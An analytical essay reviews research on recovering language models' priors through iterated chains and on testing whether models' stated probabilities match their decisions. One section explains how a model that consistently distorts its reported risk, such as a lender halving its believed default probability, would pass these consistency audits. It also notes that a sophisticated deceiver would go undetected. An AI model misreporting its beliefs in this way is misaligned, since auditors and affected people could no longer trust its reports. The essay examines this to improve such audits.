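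The analyst chooses the likelihood and does not show it to the model. Zhu and Griffiths chose what they call generic likelihood functions, which reasonably match the process the prompt describes. If the model's estimates reflect a different likelihood, the chain still converges, but not to the model's prior. Zhu and Griffiths do not work through such a case, but the four lifespans can illustrate it. Suppose the model uses the alternative likelihood from the earlier example, which treats the age as given, while the software still draws ages evenly up to the last answer. By the same argument as before, the chain settles on probabilities proportional to h × p(h) instead of p(h). For the four lifespans these are 0.04, 0.16, 0.66 and 0.14, and the average rises from 73 years to 77. The chain would converge from any starting point, and nothing in its behaviour would reveal the four-year error.

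The assumption about random draws is just as important. A model that always gave the most probable lifespan would answer 80 for every age up to 80. Its chain would soon produce only 80s, so the model would seem certain of 80 even though its prior gives a 40% chance to other lifespans. The prompt could lead a model to answer this way, because it asks what age the model "would predict". Even at temperature 1, the answers will hardly vary if the model puts nearly all its probability on one number.

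### What the chains found in GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question on a version of GPT-4 from April 2024. They began with topics that psychologists had already studied in people using the same procedure.

The most elaborate of these was about causes. In a story about a biotechnology company, GPT-4 was told how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene when not exposed to a certain protein, and how many of another 16 did when exposed. It then estimated two strengths: how often background causes activate the gene, and how often the protein activates a gene that would otherwise be off. If those strengths are 0.3 and 0.7, the gene is active in 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 = 79% of exposed fragments. The software used a formula like this to generate the next pair of samples. In a second version of the story, the protein switched genes off.

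The resulting priors looked much like those of people, who tend to assume that the candidate cause is strong but have no firm view about the background. Chains with four other stories, about pencils, allergy medicines, dogs and psychics, also gave human-like results. But earlier papers had published the human data only as figures, so Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye.

They also tested whether the recovered prior could predict new causal judgments from GPT-4, collected with samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments. To do this, they compared Bayesian models that differed only in their priors. One prior was uniform, and another, called sparse and strong, favoured explanations with a single powerful cause. The table gives the typical gap between prediction and judgment, as a root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) on a scale from 0 to 1.

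| Prior | Protein switches genes on | Protein switches genes off |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Recovered from the chains | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior beat the uniform one by only 0.02 in the first case. In the second it lost by 0.01, although its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgments (0.79 against 0.72). Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered the model's implicit prior, but these results are weak support for that, since a uniform prior requires no elicitation and did nearly as well. The difference may be small partly because a prior has little effect on the answer after 8 to 32 observations.

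In the second subject, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The software then simulated ten flips of a coin that lands heads at the predicted rate. Over the 12 steps, the answers spread towards the extremes, until most were close to all heads or all tails. People's answers form the same U-shaped pattern.

The third subject was everyday quantities: lifespans, film revenues and running times, lengths of poems, baking times of cakes and reigns of pharaohs. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. For the pharaohs, the rest of GPT-4's distribution was more accurate than people's, because people overestimate those reigns by applying modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors are often less variable than people's. GPT-4 may hold narrower priors, or it may be giving best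 guesses instead of random draws, which would also make its answers less variable.

It is also unclear whether 12 steps were enough. Zhu and Griffiths judged that the chains settled after two steps for lifespans, 11 for film revenues and one for coin flips, although the coin-flip distribution visibly kept spreading after that. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another, so it can miss a distribution that spreads evenly in both directions.

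### Dates for events that have not happened

When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 directly when superhuman AI would arrive, its responses were mostly apologies and broad ranges. To get round this, they used chains of two-stage questions, asking when AI might surpass people in all areas if it reached human level by year T. Software then drew the next T uniformly at random between 2024 and the answer. Similar chains linked fully renewable energy to zero carbon emissions, and a Moon colony to a Mars colony. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. For comparison, Zhu and Griffiths cite a 2023 expert survey that estimated a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2047.

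These results depend heavily on the likelihood the analyst assumes. A man's current age can reasonably be treated as a random point in his life, but the year in the AI question is a supposition, and GPT-4 may have reasoned forward from it. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this could affect the results. Suppose a model has no view about dates and always answers "ten years after T". Each new T falls on average halfway between 2024 and the last answer, so the chain settles at an average of 2044 and a median of about 2043. With a gap of 14 years, the median is about 2050. Medians like those Zhu and Griffiths found could therefore come from a belief about the gap between two stages, without any belief about dates. Plotting GPT-4's answers against T would help distinguish these explanations. Moving T from 2030 to 2035 should shift every answer by five years if GPT-4 is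 adding a fixed gap. Under the analyst's assumptions, the same change should only rule out the earliest answers and leave the relative odds of the later ones unchanged.

### A responder with no prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found it odd that a model should assume nearly all coins to be completely biased. They offer another explanation of the U shape. Suppose a responder sees k heads in ten flips and predicts 10k heads in 100. It repeats the observed frequency, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate, and uses no prior at all. The software then simulates ten flips with a heads probability of k/10, so the count at each step follows

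k(t) ~ Binomial(10, k(t − 1)/10).

After ten tails, this responder predicts no heads, and the software can then produce only tails, so the chain stays at zero heads. A chain that reaches ten heads likewise stays there. At every other count, chance can move the chain up or down, so each chain eventually reaches zero or ten. The average count over many chains stays the same, because each count is followed, on average, by the same count. Of the chains that start at three heads, 30% must therefore end at ten heads and 70% at zero, since no other split keeps the average at three.

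The procedure alone produces this result, which looks like a prior that expects biased coins. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at heads probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If they used the three equally often, a responder of this kind would have produced a symmetrical U-shaped distribution.

A true Gibbs sampler reaches the same distribution from any starting point, whereas the frequency-repeater's final split depends on where it began. To distinguish between the two explanations, Cui and Yu ran the coin chains on six models from every starting count between 0 and 10.

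| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails, in the proportions the formula predicts | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Similar to GPT-4o, but avoiding all heads | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A bell shape around one half | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | A bell shape around one half | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads, with a long tail | No |

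GPT-4o mini behaved like the frequency-repeater. GPT-4o's chains ended in the same place from every start, but Cui and Yu do not think GPT-4o believes coins always land heads. They found that it avoids predicting zero heads, so its chains get stuck only in the other trap, all heads. A chain can therefore pass the test even when its endpoint reflects the procedure rather than a belief about coins.

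None of the six models produced a U shape that was independent of the chain's starting value. Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so the original U shape may still have reflected a prior, but the result for GPT-4o mini makes it quite plausible that it was an artefact. All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a run of the chains on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026.

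On lifespans, every model's chains ended in similar distributions wherever they started. This shows that none of the models simply repeated the evidence, since a maximum likelihood responder would predict that each man dies at his current age. Cui and Yu also take it as a sign that the models were sampling, but the model that always answers 80 would pass the same test. They acknowledge that some deterministic responders might pass, and reply that in practice this usually indicates a specific prior. That may be right, but the chain would then reveal only the prior's most typical value, and a pension fund or an insurer also needs to know how much probability the model gives to men living to 100.

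### How slowly a Bayesian chain loses its start

The test can also fail a model that follows Bayes' rule exactly. Neither pair of researchers calculates how quickly a Bayesian chain should lose the influence of its starting point, but the calculation is short. Let the prior for a coin's heads probability be a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has mean m = a/(a + b) and acts like having already seen a + b flips, a of them heads. Under Beta(1, 1), every bias is equally likely, while the U-shaped Beta(0.1, 0.1) implies that nearly every coin is heavily biased.

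After k heads in N flips, the posterior mean is (a + k)/(N + a + b). If the last answer was θ, the average k is Nθ, so the next answer averages (a + Nθ)/(N + a + b). Subtracting m gives

average next answer − m = (θ − m) × N/(N + a + b).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance between the chain's average and the prior mean by N/(N + a + b). The table shows this for ten flips and a chain that starts at 0.3.

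| Responder | Distance kept per step | Distance left after 12 steps | Average answer after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with Beta(1, 1) | 83% | 11% | 0.48 |
| Bayesian with Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 98% | 79% | 0.34 |
| Frequency-repeater | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

A Bayesian model with a U-shaped prior would need about 116 steps to get from 0.3 to 0.48. After 12 steps, its average differs from the frequency-repeater's by only 0.04, about the size of the random error with 100 chains. An auditor who varied the starting value would see that the results depend strongly on it and might wrongly conclude that the model has no prior. The test is thus least reliable for the kind of prior that Zhu and Griffiths reported. The frequency-repeater is itself the limiting case of the Bayesian formula as a and b shrink to zero.

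Showing the model fewer flips would help. With one flip per question, the chain under Beta(0.1, 0.1) keeps 83% of its distance per step, and the frequency-repeater never moves. A model might respond differently to so little evidence, though.

An auditor can run a more direct check without a chain by asking about seven heads in ten flips a few hundred times, each in a new conversation. If the model samples from its posterior, its answers should typically vary by about 14 heads in 100 under either of the two priors in the table. A frequency-repeater will answer 70 every time. If the answers barely vary, the model is not sampling, and its chain can't be a Gibbs sampler for its prior.

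### Chains that settle without a prior

A chain can converge even when the model's answers fit no single set of beliefs. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, build chains over several unknowns at once, such as a cat's breed, coat, age and hours of sleep. At each step the model redraws one of them given the rest. The model's conditional probabilities may fit no joint distribution, as when its answers about breed given coat contradict its answers about coat given breed. The chain still has exactly one long-run distribution, and reaches it from any start, as long as every value keeps some probability. Choi and colleagues describe this distribution as a compromise among the conditional answers and find it useful for getting consistent answers to related questions, so a chain may be worth running even if it recovers no prior. But a chain that reaches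 the same distribution from every start does not show that the model held that distribution as a belief.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B for random whole numbers between 0 and 99, one at a time, and the results were far from uniform. The instruction-tuned version had its own biases. These models are small, but if a model samples badly when asked to sample, it may well not sample from its posterior when making predictions.

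Other kinds of chain show how much the set-up matters. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a text or translate it back and forth. Some chains fell into a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones. Whether variety grew or shrank depended partly on the temperature and the first sentence. We wouldn't call the sentences at the end of such a chain the model's prior over sentences, and only the assumptions behind a chain of estimates give us more reason to treat its results as a prior.

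### Estimating a prior without a chain

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, infer a prior without using a chain or assuming that the model is Bayesian. They read the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of answers across many prompts, and fit the single distribution that best accounts for them. They treat the log-odds of each answer as the sum of a prior common to all prompts, the evidence in the prompt, and noise.

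They then choose prompts that contain no evidence, so that only the prior and the noise remain. In one experiment, models estimated how many places each letter of a text had been shifted in the alphabet. The texts were random strings, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible, but the models still clearly favoured some over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, perhaps because the classic Caesar cipher uses a shift of three. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and towards larger shifts.

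The second experiment used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. In its ambiguous items, the text does not say which person the question is about, so the correct answer is "unknown". The usual bias score reflects both how often a model guesses and which way its guesses lean. Suppose one model gives 55% to the stereotyped answer, 40% to the opposite answer and 5% to "unknown", while another gives 17.5%, 2.5% and 80%. The stereotyped answer leads by 15 points in both, but the first model guesses 95% of the time and the second 20%. Cheng and colleagues found a similar contrast within Gemma 3 4B, whose scores for disability and religion were close. On disability, it rarely chose "unknown" and spread its guesses over both groups. On religion, it mostly chose "unknown" but leaned towards the stereotype when it did guess.

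This is more informative than the single score, and it avoids Cui and Yu's objection because it doesn't depend on random draws. But "prior" has a more modest meaning here. When the prompts hold no evidence, the fitted distribution is roughly an average of the model's answers, and Cheng and colleagues stress that it summarises behaviour and is not an object stored in the network. It could be the belief the model acts on when it has no evidence. To learn whether the same prior still shapes an answer about a real loan applicant, with an income and a repayment history, an auditor would have to specify how strongly that evidence favours each answer. This is again the analyst's likelihood, which Cheng and colleagues leave to future work. The method also requires access to the answer probabilities, and their experiments cover only small open-weight models.

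### Does in-context learning follow Bayes' rule?

The chains recover a prior only if the model treats the facts in a prompt as a Bayesian would treat evidence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Ren and co-authors that the 2007 convergence result carries over to language models if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Researchers have spent several years studying whether that condition holds.

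The theoretical case begins with *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, that governs how one word leads to the next. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept from the first few sentences. When a prompt lists several names with nationalities, the model can in the same way infer what the examples have in common. In effect, it weighs each possible concept by how well it explains the prompt, which is Bayesian inference with a prior learned from the training data.

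Xie and colleagues prove that such a model's top prediction becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, even though lists of unrelated examples look unlike ordinary text. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, that the documents come from a simple kind of random process, and that the concept in the prompt is among those in training and distinct enough from the others. They also trained small networks on such artificial data and saw in-context learning emerge. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical use. These results make the premise of the chains reasonable, but the chains require a random draw from the right posterior after one example, which is much more than an optimal top prediction after many.

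In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for the martingale property, which any Bayesian's predictions must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished. Suppose that 30 of the 50 recovered and a model gives patient 51 a 60% chance of recovery. The model then invents results for patients 51 to 99, one after another, and predicts the result for patient 100. If we repeat this many times, the average prediction for patient 100 should still be 60%, because invented patients contain no information about the drug. If the average shifts, the model's predictions have changed without any new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination".

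Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on simulated data. Given 50 coin-like observations, most models kept the property over the next 25 invented ones, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When the models invented 100 observations, violations were more frequent. With bell-shaped numerical data, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a written task about symptoms and disease. For some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly than it should have as real observations accumulated. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

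This is not conclusive for the chains, because the model is never given a long record of its own outputs. Each question contains one age or one set of flips, so the most similar tests are the short ones, which most models passed. But passing would not prove much, because the frequency-repeater also has the martingale property: drawing new cases at the observed rate leaves the rate unchanged on average.

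Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) compare these two possibilities directly in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that models break the exact rules, for instance by changing their predictions when the same examples come in a different order, and ask how much accuracy the models lose as a result. After 256 examples of a two-way outcome, the predictions of Qwen2.5 7B were 0.020 bits worse than those of an ideal Bayesian, and those of the 14B model were 0.011 bits worse. Both gaps are small compared with the one bit needed to record a fair coin flip. The models were also closer to the Bayesian than to a predictor that repeats observed frequencies, especially with few examples. That makes sense, because such a predictor rules out tails after a single head, which the models did not do. So these models, at least, start with something like a prior. However, Chlon and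 colleagues chose a standard prior for the Bayesian, and after 256 examples almost any prior leads to the same predictions, so the close match at that point reveals little about which prior the models have.

Most of these tests use artificial data, but *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one conversation, and computed its exact probabilities for the options before each answer. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Much of the drift disappeared when the conversation started with five answers that the model had given separately. Kim and colleagues interpret the stable phase as a coherent belief, although they note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient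 for the martingale property. They suggest that the earlier answers act as a summary of the model's own uncertainty. Auditors should be cautious about relying on the settled probabilities, because a user who asks a question once gets the first answer, from before the drift. The settled probabilities may be more coherent, but the model produces them after reading its own previous answers.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, compared a model's stated prior with the prior it uses in prediction. They wanted language models to supply starting assumptions for simple medical prediction formulas that give a weight to each patient feature, such as blood pressure. To get the stated prior, they asked GPT-3.5 for its best guess of each weight and how uncertain it was, using 100 wordings of the task. To get the prior in use, they told the model to predict as if it were such a formula,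 gave it random patients with no examples to learn from, and calculated which weights would produce its answers.

The two priors differed on all five medical datasets. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the differences were 0.15 for thyroid disease, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for diabetes and 0.39 for urinary infections. Either the stated prior misrepresents what the model knows, or the model fails to apply its knowledge when it predicts. Capstick and colleagues suspect the latter, because the weights behind the predictions were often close to zero, as if the features hardly mattered.

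Capstick and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 real examples and checked whether its weights changed as Bayes' rule requires. Its predictions followed a formula closely enough for this check on only two of the five datasets in this test. The update was approximately Bayesian for diabetes but not for heart disease. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the researchers expect newer ones to imitate a formula more reliably, which would make the comparison cleaner.

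The stated priors were still useful. In a study of people with dementia, a formula that started from them could detect urinary infections as accurately as one without them, using data from more than six months earlier. A hospital that asked GPT-3.5 which signs of infection matter would have received sound advice, but if it had let the model make the predictions, it would have relied on weights that the model had not stated.

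## Comparing stated probabilities with the model's own decisions

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 30% and then advises against treatment. The decision may not follow from the stated probability, or the model may count treating a healthy patient as worse than missing a sick one. An auditor can't tell which from a single case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, therefore examine many cases together to test whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its preferences, could hold the model's reported probabilities and make the same decisions.

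### One patient, two conversations

In one conversation, the model is given a description of a patient, such as an inpatient aged 50 to 69 with an abnormal electrocardiogram, and gives the probability that the patient has structural heart disease. In another, it is given the same description, answers whether it can make a diagnosis, and then gives the decision it would make if it had to choose. The possible actions are to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Using separate conversations keeps one answer from influencing the other. Experiments on people lack this safeguard, since asking someone for a belief can change what they do next.

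The hypothetical agent believes the patient is ill with probability b. It assigns a value u(a, θ) to each action a, where θ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The expected value of an action is (1 − b) u(a, 0) + b u(a, 1). The agent tends to choose actions with higher expected values, though its choices can be partly random. Yamin and colleagues don't assume any particular values of u, and the first of their two tests also allows the agent to be risk-averse and to exaggerate small probabilities. But information about the patient may influence the agent's choice only through b.

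### What the action adds to the report

The first test is for decision-sufficiency. An elicited belief is decision-sufficient if, once we know it, the model's action gives us no further information about the true outcome. If p is the reported probability, a is the action and θ is the true outcome, this condition is a ⊥ θ | p, so P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p) for every action.

The model has no access to the outcome, so any information its action carries about illness must come from the patient's description. In the hypothetical agent, that information can affect the action only through the belief. If the agent reports that belief exactly, its action provides no information about illness beyond what is in the report.

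Suppose a model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, treats 40 of them and declines to treat the other 60.

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Not treated | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated. But if the model had considered all 100 patients equally likely to be ill, its choice of whom to treat would have been unrelated to illness, and about 12 of the 40 treated patients would have been ill instead of 20. Something in the descriptions affected the decisions without affecting the reports. An observer who also knew the decisions could replace 30% with 50% for the treated patients and 17% for the rest, which would lower the average Brier score by about 13%, from 0.21 to 0.183.

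Recalibrating the reports would not help, because the same 100 patients would all have the same report if we replaced 30% with any other number. A badly calibrated report can still be decision-sufficient. The model would have passed this test if it had reported 60% for everyone and chosen its 40 patients without regard to illness.

A model that reports its probabilities honestly can still fail the test if its preferences vary from patient to patient, which the theory assumes they do not. For example, the 40 treated patients may have been younger, and the model may have honestly put everyone at 30% but treated the young because they tolerate the drug better. If the young also happened to be ill more often, the table would be the same. "Whatever its preferences" therefore covers only preferences that are the same for every patient. This matters less for the diagnoses in the experiment than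 it would for treatments, whose risks vary a great deal between patients.

### Whether decisions follow the reported risk

The second test checks whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its reported probability rises, which is simple when there are only two actions. If a model treats 20% of patients when it reports a probability of 10%, 60% when it reports 30%, and 40% when it reports 70%, no fixed preferences can explain why treatment becomes more common and then less common.

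With three actions, deferral can reasonably become more common and then less common, so the test needs a formula. Let d(a) = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which measures how much better an action turns out if the patient is ill than if he is healthy. The expected value of the action is u(a, 0) + p d(a), so a higher p favours actions with a higher d. If q(a | p) is the probability of choosing action a at report p, the average

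m(p) = Σ q(a | p) d(a)

must never fall as p rises.

The auditor doesn't know d, so a computer searches for the values between 0 and 1 that best fit the choices. Suppose a model rules out disease in 90% of low-risk cases and defers in the other 10%. In medium-risk cases, it rules out disease 30% of the time, defers 50% of the time and diagnoses disease 20% of the time. In high-risk cases, these figures are 5%, 15% and 80%. If d is 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, m rises from 0.05 to 0.45 to 0.875. The smaller of the two steps is 0.40, and adjusting the value for deferring raises it to about 0.41. The monotonicity margin is the largest value the smallest step can reach. If it is negative, no preferences can account for the choices.

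The search also allows preferences that favor diagnosing disease in healthy patients. A model could therefore pass even if it became less likely to diagnose disease as its reported risk rose, so an auditor should check the direction of this relationship separately.

### Sixteen pairs of model and task

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All four configurations diagnosed heart disease from hospital records, diabetes from a US health survey, and fever and colic in children from two probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, and each model answered every case five times.

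They measured decision-sufficiency in two ways. First, they estimated how much information the action gives about the outcome once the report is known, which should be zero. Second, they trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, to predict illness from the report alone and then from the report and the action together. The table gives both results and the monotonicity margin.

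| Task | Model | Extra information in the action | Fall in prediction error | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | GPT-5, minimal | 0.15 | 18% | 0.10 |
| | GPT-5, high | 0.08 | 10% | 0.06 |
| | Llama | 0.07 | 15% | 0.04 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.07 | 22% | 0.19 |
| Colic | GPT-5, minimal | 0.22 | 6% | 0.05 |
| | GPT-5, high | 0.19 | 7% | 0.06 |
| | Llama | 0.42 | 11% | 0.27 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.17 | −3% | 0.10 |
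| Fever | GPT-5, minimal | 0.14 | 0% | 0.05 |
| | GPT-5, high | 0.09 | 2% | 0.10 |
| | Llama | 0.33 | 5% | −0.01 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.21 | 2% | 0.15 |
| Diabetes | GPT-5, minimal | 0.02 | 0% | 0.00 |
| | GPT-5, high | 0.05 | 1% | 0.03 |
| | Llama | 0.27 | 30% | 0.00 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.04 | 0% | 0.01 |

All 16 pairs fail the information test, with 95% intervals entirely above zero. But for several pairs, knowing the action hardly improves the predictions, and only half of the intervals for the improvement lie above zero.

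The disagreement is too large to dismiss as a statistically significant but trivial effect. In the example of the 100 patients, the action carries 0.06 nats of information (0.09 bits) and lowers the error by 13%. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on fever, the estimate is 0.14, which is higher than in the example whether it is in nats or bits, yet the error does not fall. By a rough calculation, an ideal predictor with that much information would lower the error by 10% or more. Either the forest missed a real pattern or the information estimate is too high.

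Both are plausible. The forest used shallow trees and had only 200 different patients per task to learn from. The information estimate compares each answer with its three nearest neighbours, which may include other answers about the same patient. Those answers share an outcome and probably have similar reports and actions, so without a correction they can make actions look linked to illness. Yamin and colleagues guarded against this in the forest by keeping all five answers about a patient together. If the information test had no such safeguard, its estimates are inflated. I therefore would not take 16 failures out of 16 as proof that the reports are seriously incomplete. The evidence is much stronger for heart disease and for Llama on diabetes, where the predictions also improved.

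A good result can also be misleading. A model that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis would show little extra information, no improvement in prediction and a margin near zero, much like GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes. We could learn nothing from its actions because they hardly varied.

The models did better on the second test. Nine of the 16 margins are clearly positive, six are compatible with zero, and one, for Llama on fever, is a clear violation. None of the diabetes margins is clearly positive.

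Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the reports with isotonic regression, which adjusts probabilities to match outcomes without reversing their order. All 16 pairs still failed, and the estimated information usually rose, for example from 0.08 to 0.33 for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease. Part of that rise is probably an artifact of the recalibration, because isotonic regression often merges neighbouring reports, such as 30% and 40%, into one value. If the model's decisions differ between those two groups, they then provide information that was lost in the merger.

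A rational agent's belief about a patient should not depend on how someone will score it. When the prompt included a penalty based on squared error, Llama's stated probabilities typically changed by 22 percentage points, about twice as much as they varied between repeats of the same prompt. The other models' stated probabilities changed by about as much as they normally varied.

A further check used the law of iterated expectation, which is related to the rule in Potash's test. The hidden fact was an unknown detail about the patient. The models' discrepancies were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this coherence test, so an auditor can't substitute one kind of test for the other.

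Later work supports a fairly favourable view of the strongest models. After inferring a belief from many of a model's answers, Smolin and Wilder found that capable models usually showed little remaining dependence on the outcome, and that stated probabilities measured the inferred belief relatively well. Wilder, who co-wrote both papers, says that strong models are close to meeting the conditions on such simple tasks, but that harder settings still need testing.

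### Why passing does not confirm the report

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together capture everything that such data can test. If both hold, we can construct an agent that truly believes the reported probabilities and produces the same pattern of reports, decisions and outcomes. Any other analysis of the same data would then have to assume something about the model's preferences to refute the reports.

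But an agent with different beliefs could produce the same data. Suppose a lending model refuses applicants it believes have more than a 30% chance of default, but always reports half the probability it believes. It refuses an applicant it believes has a 40% chance and reports 20%, and it lends to one it believes has a 24% chance and reports 12%. Each report corresponds to exactly one belief, so the decision adds no information beyond the report, and refusals become more common as the reported risk rises. The model therefore passes both tests and looks like a cautious lender that refuses anyone above 15%.

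A cruder lie, such as reporting 10% for every applicant, would fail the tests because the lender's refusals would still single out the applicants more likely to default. The tests can catch a report that omits information the model uses, but not one that distorts it consistently. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver would pass. If the lender's true beliefs in this example were accurate, comparing its reports with actual defaults would reveal the distortion. An independent estimate of how it weighs a bad loan against a lost customer might also reveal it.

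A model that reports and decides at random passes if a margin of zero counts as a pass, because its actions contain no information about the outcome and its choices don't vary with its reports. Yamin and colleagues describe their method as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition, but a random model meets both requirements without using its reported belief.

### Confidence and bets

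A single decision is easier to judge if the auditor tells the model what to aim for. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for probabilities on 366 open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet at odds based on the site's forecast. In one version of the task, they told the model to maximise its expected money. In the other, they told it to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which favours smaller bets.

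Under the logarithmic rule, a bettor who believes an event has probability p should stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their money on it when the market price m is below p. At a belief of 55.4% and a price of 45.4%, that is about $18.30 of every $100. Most models' bets under this rule were further from the amounts their stated beliefs implied than never betting would have been.

Bad arithmetic could explain a stake of the wrong size, so Pal and colleagues also checked which side the models bet on. At best, 79% of a model's bets were on the side its stated belief favoured. For the GPT models, the figure was often below 50%. As a control, the models bet on a fair coin priced at 25% or 75%, and all except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side. The models' choices on the Metaculus questions were also fairly stable, with 85% to 90% agreement between the two versions of the task.

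These results show that the stated probability did not predict the bet, but they don't show that the models acted against their beliefs. The models may have held a different belief when they bet, because the two prompts differed. The betting prompt included the market price and an instruction to form an estimate first, and it allowed the model to reason. One of the two ways of measuring confidence allowed only the answer T or F, and used the probability of each letter. A shift towards the market price would not by itself explain bets on the wrong side, since a bettor whose estimate drops from 70% to 55% when the price is 45% should still bet on the event. Random variation can't explain agreement below one half either, so something systematic must separate the two estimates. Pal and colleagues accept that poor methods of measuring confidence may cause some of the inconsistency.

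They also report that, by one measure of confidence, better-calibrated models bet less consistently with their beliefs. The correlations are −0.46 and −0.25, across only seven models. Chance could easily produce either, so I would not conclude that better calibration makes models less consistent. We can reasonably conclude that good calibration does not guarantee consistent action.

In another experiment, a user challenged the model's answer, for instance by saying it was wrong. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. Like the monotonicity test, this test doesn't require knowing how often the model should back down. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when Pal and colleagues measured confidence by how often it repeated an answer, but only 0.04 when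 they used the probabilities of T and F. By the second measure, Llama was more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was on one set of factual questions.

Asking models to state their confidence made most of them more consistent in this experiment. Doing so may be a sensible precaution in use, but a test of the original belief should ask for the confidence and the decision separately.

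Pal and colleagues also gave the models a random selection of a patient's measurements, asked for the chance of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. The models' new estimates typically differed by 24 to 50 percentage points from what Bayes' rule implied. For every model except GPT-4o, these new estimates were also less accurate than both the Bayesian answer and the model's own earlier estimate. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that departures from Bayes' rule often helped, so an auditor should check outcomes before assuming that either the stated or the calculated posterior is better.

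*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that a model's confidence does affect what it does. Models that act on their confidence can still make bad decisions. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a game with hidden information in which only 1 of the 62 captures that one model made with high stated confidence was correct. Such a model can still win, so an evaluation that looked only at wins would miss its overconfidence.

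### Do stated preferences predict behaviour?

Since decisions depend on preferences as well as beliefs, an auditor may want to ask a model about its preferences too. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether a model's answers predict its behaviour. It asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and used the choices to rank the recipients. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

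The models' preferences closely predicted their advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among the recipients, it was between 0.80 and 0.91. However, asking a model which charity it prefers is similar to asking which one a user should support. The prompt also acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their own preferences.

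Refusals are better evidence because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The reasons they gave also varied with the recipient. Three models said the decision was personal in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most preferred recipients, compared with 51% to 61% for the least preferred.

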